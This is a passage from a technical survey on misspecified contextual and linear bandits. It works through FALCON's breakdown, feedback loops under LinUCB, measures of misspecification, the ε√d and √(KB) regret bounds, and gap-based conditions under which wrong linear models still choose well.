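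The mean squared error of the best linear model, averaged over both actions, is at most θ/2, which can be made arbitrarily small. Yet data from the optimal policy again include action 1 only where its reward is 1. The refitted line for action 1 is therefore flat at 1, and the updated policy takes action 1 everywhere. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that this policy loses at least 0.4275 per round relative to the optimal policy. At θ = 0.05, the optimal policy's average reward is about 0.649 and the updated policy's is 0.145. As θ shrinks, the loss approaches 0.45 rather than zero.

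With enough data from the optimal policy, LinUCB's confidence intervals shrink around this bad model. The distribution that linear Thompson sampling draws its coefficients from also concentrates on the model, and FALCON's action probabilities converge to the policy the model induces. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that the example "calls into question the validity of any model update step" in algorithms that rely on realizability.

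The example proves that the confidence intervals are invalid and that the regret after one update need not be small even when the misspecification is small. It doesn't show that LinUCB would keep losing 0.4275 per round, because it assumes the data come from the optimal policy. A learner that overrates action 1 will take it in contexts where its reward is 0.1, and those rewards will lower the fitted line.

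Underrating an action is harder to correct than overrating it, because the learner seldom takes an action it underrates. But overrating can also persist, as it does in the step-function example. The line for action 1 rises above 0.5 at the threshold of x = 0.419, so the learner wrongly takes action 1 for x between 0.419 and 0.5 and keeps observing rewards of 0. These observations don't correct the error because they already count in the fit, and lowering the line in that interval would make the fit worse elsewhere.

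### FALCON+ alternates between good and bad epochs

FALCON+ fits each model only to the previous epoch's data, which led to a cycle in the calculation above. Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey (2021) ran FALCON+ on the same example, with noise of variance 1, in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*. Epoch m began at round 2^m, and they averaged over 50 runs. Individual runs switched between epochs of very low and very high regret. The average regret across runs fell at first and then began to rise.

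One run illustrates the cycle. For about seven epochs, the learner chose nearly at random and its fits stayed close to 1.5x − 0.25. By epoch 8, γ was large enough that the learner almost always took the action with the higher prediction, so it followed a nearly optimal policy. This skewed the data from epoch 8, and the model for epoch 9 was far from the best fit under random choice. That model's mistakes led the learner to take action 1 in contexts where it had rarely done so, which gave more balanced data and a good model for epoch 10. By then γ was larger still, and the cycle began again.

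Inverse gap weighting explores most where the two predictions are close, so its data differ somewhat from those in the table, which come from even exploration below x = 0.5. Consider a learner that applies it to the good fit, which predicts 1.5x − 0.25 for action 1 and 0.5 for the other action. With γ = 10, the next fitted line for action 1 crosses 0.5 at x = 0.46, which does little harm. With γ = 100, it crosses at x = 0.05, and the next induced policy earns 0.527. With γ = 1,000, it never crosses, and the learner prefers action 1 everywhere. Under realizability, raising γ as data accumulate lowers regret per round.

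Making each epoch twice as long as the last adds to the loss, because the model stays fixed until the epoch ends. If good and bad epochs alternate, the bad ones contain between a third and two thirds of all rounds, depending on which kind came last. If the learner always takes action 1 in bad epochs, it loses 0.25 per round in them, so its average loss over all rounds swings between about 0.08 and 0.17 and never approaches zero.

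These are constructed problems with one context variable and two actions, and they don't show how often such failures happen in applications. Foster and colleagues write that algorithms based on reward models have performed strongly in experiments but can fail when the model is misspecified.

### When FALCON's guarantee lapses

FALCON's regret bound doesn't fail at once under misspecification. The proof requires the model's mean squared error, on the distribution that generated its data, to be at most K/(4γ²). Krishnamurthy and colleagues split this error into two parts. With high probability, a model fitted to n rounds satisfies

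mean squared error ≤ B + ξ(n)

The estimation error ξ(n) comes from noise and shrinks as n grows. B, the squared misspecification, is the mean squared error of the best model in F under the least favourable way of choosing actions that the class allows. Collecting more data does not change B.

They then set γ = √(K/(8ξ)), which is smaller than FALCON+'s choice by a factor of √2. With this γ, the proof's limit on the error, K/(4γ²), equals 2ξ, so the error B + ξ is within the limit whenever B is at most ξ. This is true in early epochs, when there are few data and the estimation error ξ is larger than the misspecification B. The induction over these epochs therefore holds without realizability, and regret per round has the same bound as if the model class contained f*.

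Once ξ drops below B, the argument no longer works. The algorithm keeps raising γ as if the model's error were still shrinking, but the error can't be expected to fall below B. The guarantee lasts one epoch beyond the last one in which B ≤ ξ, because the model used in the extra epoch was fit to data that still met the condition. After that, expected regret per round may rise. The regret bound at the changeover is about 20√(KB) per round. Krishnamurthy and colleagues later use this bound to design Safe-FALCON, which returns to an earlier policy when rewards drop.

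In the step-function example, B is 1/16, the squared error of the best line for action 1 when the learner takes that action everywhere. For their simulation, Krishnamurthy and colleagues took ξ(n) from the upper tail of a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, divided by n. At the 95% level, this is about 6/n, which falls below 1/16 once n exceeds 96, so an epoch of 64 rounds meets the condition but one of 128 rounds doesn't. The guarantee therefore ends with epoch 7, at round 255.

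The damage may not begin when the guarantee ends. At the changeover, the bound is about 7 per round, but no policy in this problem can lose more than 0.5, so the bound was uninformative even while it held. With FALCON+'s theoretical schedule, γ would be only about 3.3 in epoch 8, and a learner with the good fit would still take action 1 in roughly a third of the rounds where x < 0.5. For γ to reach 100, the previous epoch would need about 120,000 rounds. The paper's appendix describes γ in the simulation as proportional to 1/ξ, while the theorem uses 1/√ξ. The 1/ξ schedule is faster and would bring on the bad epochs much sooner. They would still occur under the slower schedule, only later, because γ still grows without limit.

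### The same experiment can end in opposite policies

In an example from Guo and Xu, misspecification makes the final policy depend on chance. The context is −4 or 1 with equal probability. One action has mean reward 1/2 and the other 1/12, regardless of context. The learner fits the model θ_a · x to each action. This model has no intercept, so it must equal zero at x = 0 and cannot represent a constant reward other than zero.

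Least squares without an intercept gives θ̂ = Σ x·r / Σ x². Suppose an action has mean reward μ, and a share q of the rounds in which the learner took it had context −4. With plenty of data, the slope is

θ̂ = μ ( −4q + (1 − q) ) / ( 16q + (1 − q) ) = μ (1 − 5q) / (1 + 15q)

The sign of the slope depends only on the mix of contexts in the action's data. The slope is μ if all the data come from context 1, zero if a fifth come from context −4, and −μ/4 if all come from context −4.

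That mix depends in turn on the slopes. When x = 1, the action with the larger slope has the higher prediction. When x = −4, it's the action with the smaller slope. Once LinUCB's bonuses are small, the learner therefore favours one action in one context and the other action in the other. Guo and Xu also clip the probabilities, so that the learner takes the favoured action 99% of the time and the other 1%. The formula then gives these slopes:

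| Context in which the learner favours the better action | Slope for the better action | Slope for the worse action |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0.413 | −0.021 |
| x = −4 | −0.125 | 0.069 |

The pattern in each row sustains itself. In the first row, the better action has the larger slope, so the learner keeps favouring it at x = 1. In the second, the better action has the smaller slope, so the learner keeps favouring it at x = −4. Early noise determines which pattern develops.

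Guo and Xu ran clipped LinUCB 2,500 times for 10,000 steps each. The final slope estimates formed two separate clusters across runs, and so did the final probabilities of each action at x = −4. When they replaced LinUCB with a policy that chose actions at random, the slope estimates formed a single cluster.

The two outcomes earn the same reward, about 0.292 per round, because in each the learner takes the better action half the time. Choosing at random earns exactly as much, and always taking the better action would earn 0.5. No pair of unequal slopes gives the better action the higher predicted reward in both contexts, so this loss comes from the model class, and a different update rule that still followed the predictions would not avoid it. The feedback determines which people bear the loss. People with context −4 nearly always get the better action in some runs and nearly always get the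 worse one in others.

Guo and Xu show that anyone analysing the data afterwards can correct the bias in the slopes by weighting each observation by the inverse of its action's probability. They also show that the corrected estimates still don't follow the normal distribution that standard confidence intervals assume, because their variance differs across runs depending on which policy the algorithm settled on.

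The estimate may also never converge. Guo and Xu prove that the ridge regression estimate does not converge if action probabilities vary continuously with the fitted coefficients and every set of coefficients changes when the learner refits to the data those coefficients generate. In their setting, if every action also keeps a fixed minimum probability, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of coefficients stays the same after refitting, so this kind of failure requires probabilities that can come arbitrarily close to zero. A learner may fail to converge even when refitting would leave some policy unchanged. The step-function example has such a policy, with its threshold at 0.419, but a learner that refits only to its latest data moves away from it.

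## How is misspecification measured, and how much regret must it cost?

Misspecification is a distance between the true reward function f* and the model class F. The strictest measure is the largest error over all contexts and actions, while others average the error over the contexts that occur or over the data that a policy would collect. The choice of measure matters because each theorem on unavoidable regret uses a particular one. For linear models with d features and a largest error of ε, a learner may be unable to avoid regret of order ε√d in every round, however long it runs.

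### Measures of misspecification

The uniform error ε is the smallest error that a single model can guarantee in every context and for every action:

ε = min over f in F of max over x, a of | f(x, a) − f*(x, a) |

One rare context that no model fits is enough to make ε large. Foster and colleagues therefore average over the contexts x_1, …, x_T that actually occur:

ε_T = min over f in F of √( (1/T) Σ_t max_a ( f(x_t, a) − f*(x_t, a) )² )

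The model must still be accurate for every action in common contexts, including actions the learner never takes. But errors in rare contexts add little to ε_T, which is never larger than ε.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues average over actions too. Their B, familiar from the analysis of FALCON, assumes the least favourable rule p for choosing actions:

B = max over p in K(F) of min over f in F of E_x E_{a ~ p(·|x)} [ ( f(x, a) − f*(x, a) )² ]

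K(F) is the set of rules that depend on the context only through the predictions of some model in F. Examples are greedy choice, ε-greedy and inverse gap weighting. In B, the best model can differ from rule to rule, whereas ε_T requires one model to fit all actions at once. Therefore, √B is at most about ε_T when contexts are independent and there are many rounds.

The simplest measure, U, is the mean squared error of the best model when the learner picks actions uniformly at random, as in a randomised trial. Uniform choice belongs to K(F), and no rule can take an action more than K times as often as uniform choice does, so B lies between U and K·U.

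In the step-function example, action 1's mean reward jumps from 0 to 1. A line has nearly the same value just below the jump as just above it, so its largest error is at least 0.5. A flat line at 0.5 achieves this error, so ε = 0.5. The least-squares line, 1.5x − 0.25, has the same largest error. The uniform error therefore doesn't distinguish the least-squares line, which induces the optimal policy, from the flat line, which ignores the context.

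Here B is 1/16, the squared error when the learner always takes action 1. Uniform sampling takes action 1 half the time, and action 2's line has no error, so U = 1/32 = 0.03125.

The table gives square roots, so all four measures are in units of reward. The last column is for the problem from the previous section in which action 1's mean reward jumps from 0.1 to 1 at x = 1 − θ, with θ = 0.05.

| Measure | Jump from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 | Jump from 0.1 to 1 at x = 0.95 |
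|---|---|---|
| Uniform error ε | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Average over contexts ε_T | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| √B | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| √U | 0.18 | 0.13 |

In the second problem, the last three measures fall to zero as θ shrinks, while ε stays at 0.45. The loss from refitting to the optimal policy's data also approaches 0.45, but that loss comes from the update rule, and a better rule could avoid it. A lower bound concerns the loss that no algorithm, or no algorithm of a certain kind, can avoid.

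A learner cannot compute any of these measures directly, because they all depend on the unknown f*. Foster and colleagues remark that ε and ε_T do not appear possible to estimate without knowing f*. Even for U, the residuals from a randomised trial combine misspecification with noise, and the learner would need to know the noise variance to separate them.

### Nearly orthogonal features can hide a good action

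In reinforcement learning, where actions also affect later contexts, a linear model that is within ε of the truth everywhere does not guarantee that an agent can find a nearly optimal policy in a modest number of trials. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* For tasks of H steps and linear models with an error of order √(H/d), the number of trials needed can grow exponentially with H.

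Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) adapted the argument to bandits in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*. Their setting has one context and K actions, each with a known vector of d features. Rewards have no noise, so trying an action once reveals its exact reward. The learner tries actions one at a time and must then name an action whose reward is within δ of the best.

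Suppose there are K actions whose feature vectors have length 1 and are nearly orthogonal, with the inner product of any two between −ε and ε. One secret action, a*, has reward 1 and the others have reward 0. A linear model that uses the features of a* as its coefficients predicts 1 for a* and between −ε and ε for every other action, so its uniform error is at most ε. But trying any other action gives a reward of 0, which only rules out that action. In the worst case, any learner therefore needs an average of at least (K + 1)/2 trials to find a*, the same as it would need without features.

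In d dimensions, at most d vectors can be exactly at right angles to one another, but the number that can be nearly so grows exponentially with d. The construction works whenever d is at least 8 log K / ε². After rescaling the rewards, Lattimore and colleagues conclude that for any δ > ε there are features for which the learner needs at least

½ exp( ((d − 1)/8) · (ε/δ)² )

trials. With 1,000 features and δ = 2ε, this is about 18 trillion. If the learner accepts δ = 10ε, the bound falls below 2. With 100 features and δ = 2ε, it is only about 11. The bound is therefore severe only when δ is well below ε√d, and with a moderate number of features it may have little force.

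Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, relate the result to finding a needle in a haystack. The features in the example allow an accurate approximation of the rewards but don't help identify the best action. Earlier theorems had shown that similar problems are tractable when the eluder dimension is small. The eluder dimension is roughly the number of actions a learner can try in sequence and still be unable to predict the reward of the next one. Van Roy and Dong reconcile the results by showing that the example violates the assumptions of those theorems.

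It can help to assume that only s of the d features have non-zero coefficients, even if the learner doesn't know which. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (Dong and Yang, 2023) gives an algorithm that, under this assumption, finds an action within order ε of the best after a number of trials proportional to (1/ε)^s times the number of ways to choose s features from d. For ε = 0.01, d = 100 and s = 2, this product is about 50 million. Dong and Yang also prove that any algorithm this accurate needs a number of trials exponential in s, so the result is useful only when very few features matter.

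### A good choice of trials limits the error to order ε√d

In the same paper, Lattimore and colleagues show that a learner needs few trials if a larger error is acceptable. Their method uses optimal experimental design, the theory of choosing which measurements to take before fitting a model.

Suppose the learner puts a share ρ(a) of its data on each action a, and define

G = Σ_a ρ(a) a aᵀ

where a also stands for the action's feature vector. The quantity bᵀG⁻¹b is proportional to the variance of the least-squares prediction for action b. A theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz from 1960 guarantees that some choice of ρ makes this quantity at most d for every action at once. This optimal design needs at most d(d + 1)/2 different actions.

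Misspecification spreads through the fit as follows. The prediction for b is a weighted sum of the observed rewards, with weight ρ(a)·bᵀG⁻¹a on action a. If each observed reward differs by at most ε from the linear model that is accurate everywhere, the prediction for b moves by at most

ε Σ_a ρ(a) | bᵀG⁻¹a | ≤ ε √( bᵀG⁻¹b ) ≤ ε√d

The first inequality holds because an average is never larger than the root of the average square. The true reward of b may differ from the linear model by up to another ε, so the total error is at most ε(1 + √d).

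The errors do add up to ε√d in an example with d = 100 features and ε = 0.01. Each of 100 actions has a different feature equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. Another action, b, has all 100 features equal to 0.1, so the linear prediction for b is 0.1 times the sum of the other actions' rewards. If each of those rewards is 0.01 above the linear model, the prediction for b is too high by 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1, or ten times ε. The learner could correct this by trying b, but there are 2^100 actions whose features are all 0.1 or −0.1, and it can't try them all.

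With an optimal design, the number of actions to try can grow with d². Lattimore and colleagues use a nearly optimal design, which needs at most 4d log log d + 16 actions, but bᵀG⁻¹b can be as large as 2d. For d = 100, that is about 627 actions, regardless of how many there are in total. The action with the highest prediction is then within 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best. For ε = 0.01, this bound is about 0.30, three times ε√d.

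The factor √d is a worst case over features. If the actions are points x between 0 and 1 and the model is a line, the learner can try x = 0 and x = 1. A line that is small at both ends is small everywhere between them, so errors at the ends don't grow in the middle. Lattimore and colleagues measure this growth with a factor λ_q, the largest ratio between a linear function's maximum size over all actions and its maximum size on q actions, where the q actions are chosen to make that ratio as small as possible. With q trials, a learner can estimate every reward to within just over ε(1 + 2λ_q), but it can't guarantee ε(1 + λ_q). For a line on an interval, λ_2 is 1, so the error is at most about 3ε.

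### Why supervised learning avoids the factor √d

In ordinary supervised learning, the test examples come from the same distribution as the training data. Lattimore and colleagues cite standard results showing that least squares then has a mean squared error of order d/n + ε² after n noiseless examples. The first term vanishes as n grows, leaving a typical error of order ε with no factor of √d.

The error for an unusual action like b can still be large, but it hardly affects the average if b is rare in the data. If b is common, the fit accounts for it. In the example with one hidden good action, a model that predicts 0 for everything has a mean squared error of only 1/K under uniform sampling. That would be excellent in supervised learning, but the model doesn't help find the good action.

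A bandit learner picks the action with the highest predicted reward rather than drawing one from the old data. When there are many actions, the highest prediction is likely to be an overestimate.

### The regret bound for linear models

To bound regret, Lattimore and colleagues use an algorithm called phased elimination. In each phase, it computes a nearly optimal design for the remaining actions, takes them in those proportions, fits a linear model and discards actions with clearly inferior predictions. Each phase is about twice as long as the last. With a fixed set of K actions, regret is at most of order

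√( dT log(KT) ) + ε√d · T log T

The factor of log T in the second term arises because each phase may discard the best remaining action and keep one that is worse by an amount of order ε√d. A learner that knows ε can avoid this by discarding actions more cautiously. If the number of actions is very large, the first term becomes d√T up to logarithmic factors, so the usual summary is

regret of order d√T + ε√d · T

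The first term is the price of learning a linear model that is exactly right, and the second is the price of misspecification. With ε = 0.01 and d = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, they are:

| Rounds T | d√T | ε√d · T | Sum per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.20 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.11 |

Misspecification adds 0.1 per round to the regret bound, so the bound never falls below that, however much data is collected. At first this is small compared with the regret from learning, but it equals it after a million rounds and exceeds it from then on. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/√d, which is 0.1 here.

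In this formula, doubling the number of features doubles the first term and multiplies the √d in the second by 1.41. The second term therefore falls only if the new features reduce ε by more than 29%.

Lattimore and colleagues prove a lower bound on regret with the hidden action again. For some set of features, every algorithm has regret of at least

ε √( (d − 1) / (8 log K) ) · min( T, (K − 1)/2 )

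on some problem with uniform error ε. The linear growth lasts until T is about half the number of actions, because a learner with more rounds than that has time to look for the good action by trying them all. With ε = 0.01, d = 100, a million rounds and two million actions, the bound is about 0.009 per round, roughly a tenth of ε√d. The upper and lower bounds thus agree on how regret grows with ε, d and T up to logarithms, but in this example they leave a wide gap.

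The term ε√d·T also appears in later work. In *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*, Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020) find the same √d factor in reinforcement learning and prove a lower bound that matches up to constants and logarithms. According to *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025), Bogunovic and Krause obtained the same upper bound in 2021 for a related class of models and showed that a term of order εT is unavoidable there. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) studies contexts that depend on earlier ones and still uses phased elimination for misspecified rewards.

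Phased elimination needs a fixed set of actions, so it doesn't extend easily to contexts that change from round to round. Plain LinUCB handles changing contexts but doesn't satisfy the bound. Lattimore and colleagues give a counterexample with two features. With ε = 0.01, only one action is available during the first 50 million of 100 million rounds, and its features alternate between (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01). A linear model with coefficients (0.5, −0.5) predicts rewards of 0.005 and −0.005, but the true rewards are −0.005 and 0.005, so the model is off by 0.01 both times. LinUCB instead learns coefficients very close to (−0.5, 0.5), which fit these data almost perfectly.

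In the remaining rounds, the learner can choose between an action with features (2, 1) and one with features (0, 0). The true rewards are 0.5 and 0. LinUCB predicts −0.5 for the better action and adds a bonus of about 0.43, so it takes the other one. That action's features are all zero, so LinUCB learns nothing about the coefficients and loses 0.5, about 35 times ε√d, in every round from then on. If the learner knows ε, enlarging the bonus in proportion to ε restores the bound. Foster and colleagues later removed the need to know ε.

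Knowing the size of the misspecification matters more when the learner must certify its answer. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) studies the task of finding every nearly optimal action with a stated level of confidence. If the learner has an upper bound on the misspecification, it can widen its confidence intervals by that bound times √d. If it knows only that the model is wrong, and has no such bound, the task is equivalent to one with no model.

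### The √(KB) bound for policies built from the model class

For general model classes with K separate actions, Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove a lower bound in terms of B. It applies to learners that choose actions by rules in K(F) or by random mixtures of them. These learners include SquareCB, FALCON, ε-greedy, and Thompson sampling when it draws a model from F and follows the induced policy. The theorem may not cover LinUCB because its bonuses depend directly on the features, although its choices approach the greedy ones as the bonuses shrink.

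In this example, contexts x are spread uniformly between 0 and K. Action 1 has reward α when x is between 0 and 1, action 2 has reward α when x is between 1 and 2, and so on. Every action has reward 0 outside its own interval. The model class contains only models that ignore the context and predict one constant for each action.

The optimal policy matches the action to the interval and earns α every time. A rule in K(F) can't depend on the context, because the predictions don't. Whatever action it takes, it earns α/K on average and loses (1 − 1/K)α. The best constant prediction for each action is α/K, with a mean squared error of

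B = α² (K − 1) / K²

Solving for α and substituting gives a loss of √((K − 1)B) per round, which is at least √(KB/2). With 10 actions and α = 1/3, B is 0.01, so the typical prediction error is 0.1, but the learner loses 0.3 per round.

This bound depends on the restriction to K(F). As long as the learner chooses actions through models in F, no improvement to the update rule would help. A learner free to use the context could discover which action goes with which interval in a few dozen rounds, because rewards in the interval example have no noise. The result of Lattimore and colleagues instead applies to every algorithm, because the observed rewards don't identify the best action.

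The size of B also doesn't determine the loss in a particular problem. In the step-function example, √(KB) is √(2/16), or about 0.35, yet a model in the class induces the optimal policy. The theorem shows that for each K and each B up to 1/(2K), some problem and class force a loss of this order.

The inequality used in FALCON's proof makes an upper bound of the same order plausible. When a learner picks actions uniformly, its model's mean squared error can be at most K times larger under any other policy. A model with mean squared error B on such data therefore estimates every policy's value to within √(KB). Krishnamurthy and colleagues achieve this order of loss with Safe-FALCON, so methods of this kind can't improve the rate.

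The interval example also shows why averaging over actions can give a tighter bound. The best constant model for ε_T predicts α/2 for every action, so ε_T is α/2, or about 0.17 for 10 actions. A bound of the form ε_T√K then gives 0.53, although no policy can lose more than 0.33. In the same example, √(KB) is 0.32, close to the actual loss of 0.3.

### One changed reward can cost regret linear in T

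Theorem 1 of *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) applies to any algorithm whose regret is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors, on every problem with exactly linear rewards. For each such algorithm, there is a linear problem where changing the mean reward of a single action makes regret grow in proportion to T.

The proof starts from a linear problem with about √T actions, one of which is much better than the rest. To keep regret at order d√T, the algorithm can take inferior actions at most about d√T times in total. Since there are about √T of them, at least one is tried, on average, a number of times that doesn't grow with T. Ghosh and colleagues raise that action's reward until it becomes the best action. With so few trials, the noisy rewards often look much as they did before the change, so there is a fixed positive probability that the algorithm keeps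 taking the action that was originally best.

A simplified version with more actions shows how large the regret can be. Suppose T is a million, d is 10, and the algorithm's regret on linear problems is at most d√T = 10,000. One action has reward 0.5 and 100,000 others have reward 0. Each inferior choice adds 0.5 to the regret, so the algorithm makes at most 20,000 of them on average, or 0.2 per inferior action. Some inferior action therefore has at least an 80% chance of never being tried. If that action's reward is changed to 1, the algorithm behaves exactly as before in the runs where it never tries the action, and it loses at least 0.5 in every round, or 500,000 in total.

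This is consistent with the upper bound of d√T + ε√d·T, which is also linear in T whenever ε is a fixed positive number. The bound guarantees a small loss per round only when ε is small, which it isn't here. If the changed action's features are an average of other inferior actions' features, every linear model is off by at least 0.5 on at least one of these actions. Then ε is at least 0.5 and ε√d is at least 1.58, which is more than the largest possible loss.

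Average measures make the misspecification in the same problem look much smaller. Only one action in 100,001 departs from the original linear model, so U is at most 0.00001. Multiplying 0.00001 by the number of actions gives about 1, which is why the factor K in bounds such as √(KB) can't be dropped.

The number of actions in the theorem also grows with T, and the action to change depends on the algorithm, so the theorem doesn't describe one fixed problem on which every such algorithm fails forever. With a fixed number of actions, a learner can eventually try each one often enough to estimate its reward. The standard UCB algorithm does this by keeping a separate average and confidence bonus for each action and ignoring the features. Its regret is of order √(KT), up to logarithms, whether or not the rewards are linear. In the example with 100,001 actions, that is about 316,000 after a million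 rounds, compared with 10,000 for the linear algorithm when its model is right. The linear algorithm learns faster because it rarely or never tries most actions, which also makes it vulnerable when the model is wrong.

Theorem 2 of Ghosh and colleagues shows that OFUL can fail with only two actions. The first action's only feature is 1 and the second's is 2, so the linear model requires the second reward to be twice the first. Suppose the true mean rewards are −0.6 and −0.4. OFUL starts with the second action because positive coefficients are still plausible and would give it the higher reward. The observed rewards soon push the estimated coefficient below zero, and OFUL switches to the first action, which has the higher predicted reward under any negative coefficient. The first action's rewards are also negative, so the estimate stays negative and OFUL incurs regret of 0.2 per round from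 then on. OFUL also fails when the mean rewards are 0.6 and 0.4, because it keeps taking the second action although the first is better.

Ghosh and colleagues also measured how far from linear a real dataset was. They took search results that people had rated from 0 to 4 in a Yahoo! ranking competition and grouped them into 500 clusters. Each cluster served as an action with 50 features, and its average rating was the mean reward. A linear regression left an average residual of 0.15 and a largest residual of 0.67, or about 0.04 and 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. The uniform error is therefore at most 0.17. Taking ε = 0.17 gives ε√d of about 1.2, which is too large to guarantee anything. In their experiments on these data, UCB had lower regret than OFUL.

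## When does a wrong model still lead to good choices?

A model can be wrong about the size of the rewards and still lead to optimal choices, as long as it ranks the best action first in each context. An error shared by all actions in a context doesn't change their ranking. Other errors are harmless if they are small compared with the gap, which is the difference in mean reward between the best action and the next best. Suppose the gap is at least Δ in every context and some model in F is within ε of the true mean reward everywhere. The model can underestimate the best action by at most ε and overestimate any other by at most ε, so if ε is below Δ/2, it still ranks the best action first and its induced policy is optimal.

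The learner still has to find a model with the right ranking using only the rewards of the actions it takes. In the hidden-action example of Lattimore and colleagues, such a model exists, but finding it can take a very long time. A useful condition must therefore also ensure that fitting a model to the learner's own data produces the right ranking.

### Errors that are small compared with the gap

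In *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) prove such a result for linear models with d features and contexts that change from round to round. If the uniform error ε is at most about Δ/√d, up to logarithmic factors, then with high probability their algorithm's regret is at most of order d²/Δ, however long it runs. The corresponding bound for OFUL under realizability is of order d² log(T)/Δ.

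The algorithm, DS-OFUL, chooses actions as OFUL does but leaves most rounds out of the regression. For the chosen action, it computes the uncertainty u = √(φᵀA⁻¹φ), which is OFUL's bonus without the multiplier. The round enters the regression only if u is at least a threshold Γ. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the proof runs as follows:

1. Each round that enters the regression lowers the uncertainty of similar actions, so at most d/Γ² rounds ever enter.
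2. With n rounds in the regression, the prediction for an action differs from that of the best linear model by at most (√d + ε√n)·u. In OFUL, n keeps growing. In DS-OFUL, n is at most d/Γ², so for any action with u below Γ, misspecification contributes at most ε√d.
3. In a round that stays out of the regression, regret is therefore at most ε√d + Γ√d. With Γ near Δ/√d and ε small enough, this is less than Δ. Every wrong choice costs at least Δ, so the learner must have chosen the best action.

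All the regret comes from the rounds used in the regression, which are limited in number. The learner needs to know Δ to set Γ, but Zhang and colleagues show that SupLinUCB achieves the same order of regret without knowing it. SupLinUCB runs a separate regression for each threshold (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on) and discards clearly inferior actions before moving to the next.

The experiment used 100 random actions with d = 16 features, a gap Δ of about 0.18, and noise with a standard deviation of 1. For both algorithms, ε was 0.02, which is below Δ/√d ≈ 0.045. The table gives averages over eight runs of 10,000 rounds.

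| Algorithm | Total regret (± standard deviation) | Regret in the last 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| OFUL | 405 ± 77 | 4.9 |
| DS-OFUL, Γ = 0.02 | 327 ± 68 | 0 |
| DS-OFUL, Γ = 0.05 | 236 ± 40 | 0 |
| DS-OFUL, Γ = 0.08 | 412 ± 567 | 22 |
| DS-OFUL, Γ = 0.13 | 1,790 ± 1,919 | 174 |
| SupLinUCB | 748 ± 330 | 0 |

The best threshold is close to Δ/√d, as the theory predicts. Raising it by less than a factor of two is enough to make DS-OFUL erratic, because the algorithm then leaves out data it needs. Plain OFUL also does well, losing only 0.005 per round by the end.

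The experiment is far outside the range that the theorem covers. With the theorem's constants and a 5% chance of failure, the guarantee for this problem holds only for ε up to about 0.00007. Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same dependence on Δ/√d, but for 16 features and 100 actions it applies only when ε exceeds about 0.85. Most practical values of ε fall between these two thresholds, where neither theorem applies.

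The step-function example fails the condition. Its gap Δ is 0.5 in every context, and two lines have four coefficients (d = 4), so Δ/√d is 0.25, while ε is 0.5. It also fails the simpler condition that ε be below Δ/2, although the line 1.5x − 0.25 ranks the actions correctly. A small enough maximum error guarantees the correct ranking, but this example shows that it isn't necessary.

### Errors that shrink near the best action

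A uniform bound requires the same accuracy for terrible actions as for good ones. Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, instead let the permitted error grow with an action's shortfall from the best reward. They consider a fixed set of actions without contexts and assume that some linear model f satisfies

| f(a) − f*(a) | ≤ ρ · ( max f* − f*(a) ) for every action a

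where ρ is less than 1. With ρ = 0.2 and a best reward of 0.9, the model must predict exactly 0.9 for the best action. It may be off by 0.01 for an action with reward 0.85 and by 0.16 for one with reward 0.1. A model that meets this condition always has the same best action as the true rewards.

Under this condition, LinUCB has regret of order d√T up to logarithmic factors, as it does under realizability, if ρ is small enough. Liu, Yin and Wang bound the damage from misspecification by the regret itself. Suppose the chosen action has regret r. The model f overrates it by at most ρr, so r is at most the regret that f assigns to the action, plus ρr. Rearranging gives

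r ≤ (regret according to f) / (1 − ρ)

and the numerator is at most twice LinUCB's bonus, as long as f stays inside the confidence ellipsoid.

Misspecification also biases the data, but the bias in each observation is at most ρ times the regret of the action taken. As the learner's choices improve, its new data therefore come closer to a linear model. In the step-function example, by contrast, better choices produce data that worsen the fit.

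The proof needs ρ to be below about 1/(8d√(log T)), so that the accumulated bias doesn't push f out of the ellipsoid. Liu, Yin and Wang observe that 1/√(log T) is still 0.19 when T is a trillion, and conclude that LinUCB tolerates a constant level of misspecification in most practical cases. But the factor 1/(8d) lowers the limit much more. With 100 features, a million rounds, and features, coefficients and noise of size 1, ρ must be below about 0.0004.

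They conjectured that a different algorithm could handle any ρ below 1. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) disproved this in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* by showing that the limit is about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The hidden-action example shows why, since its linear model is exact for the secret action and off by at most ε for the others, whose rewards are all 1 lower. The example therefore satisfies the condition with ρ = ε, and such examples exist once ε is about √(8 log K / d).

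The same paper connects the condition to research on corrupted rewards. Let C be the total amount by which the mean rewards of the chosen actions differ from a linear model. If an algorithm has regret of order d√T + dC, and C is at most ρ times the regret, then

regret ≤ d√T + dρ · regret

up to constants. If dρ is at most 1/2, regret is at most 2d√T. This argument works for any algorithm with such a bound, and Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues extend it to reinforcement learning, but it needs ρ to be of order 1/d. They reach 1/√d with a specialised algorithm.

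*No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) achieves the same order of regret with phased elimination. It allows ρ up to 1/(16√d), regardless of the number of rounds. With 100 features, this limit is about 0.006, or about 15 times what the LinUCB theorem allows for a million rounds. Regret is of order √(dT log(KT)), or log T if the gap between the best action and the rest is fixed.

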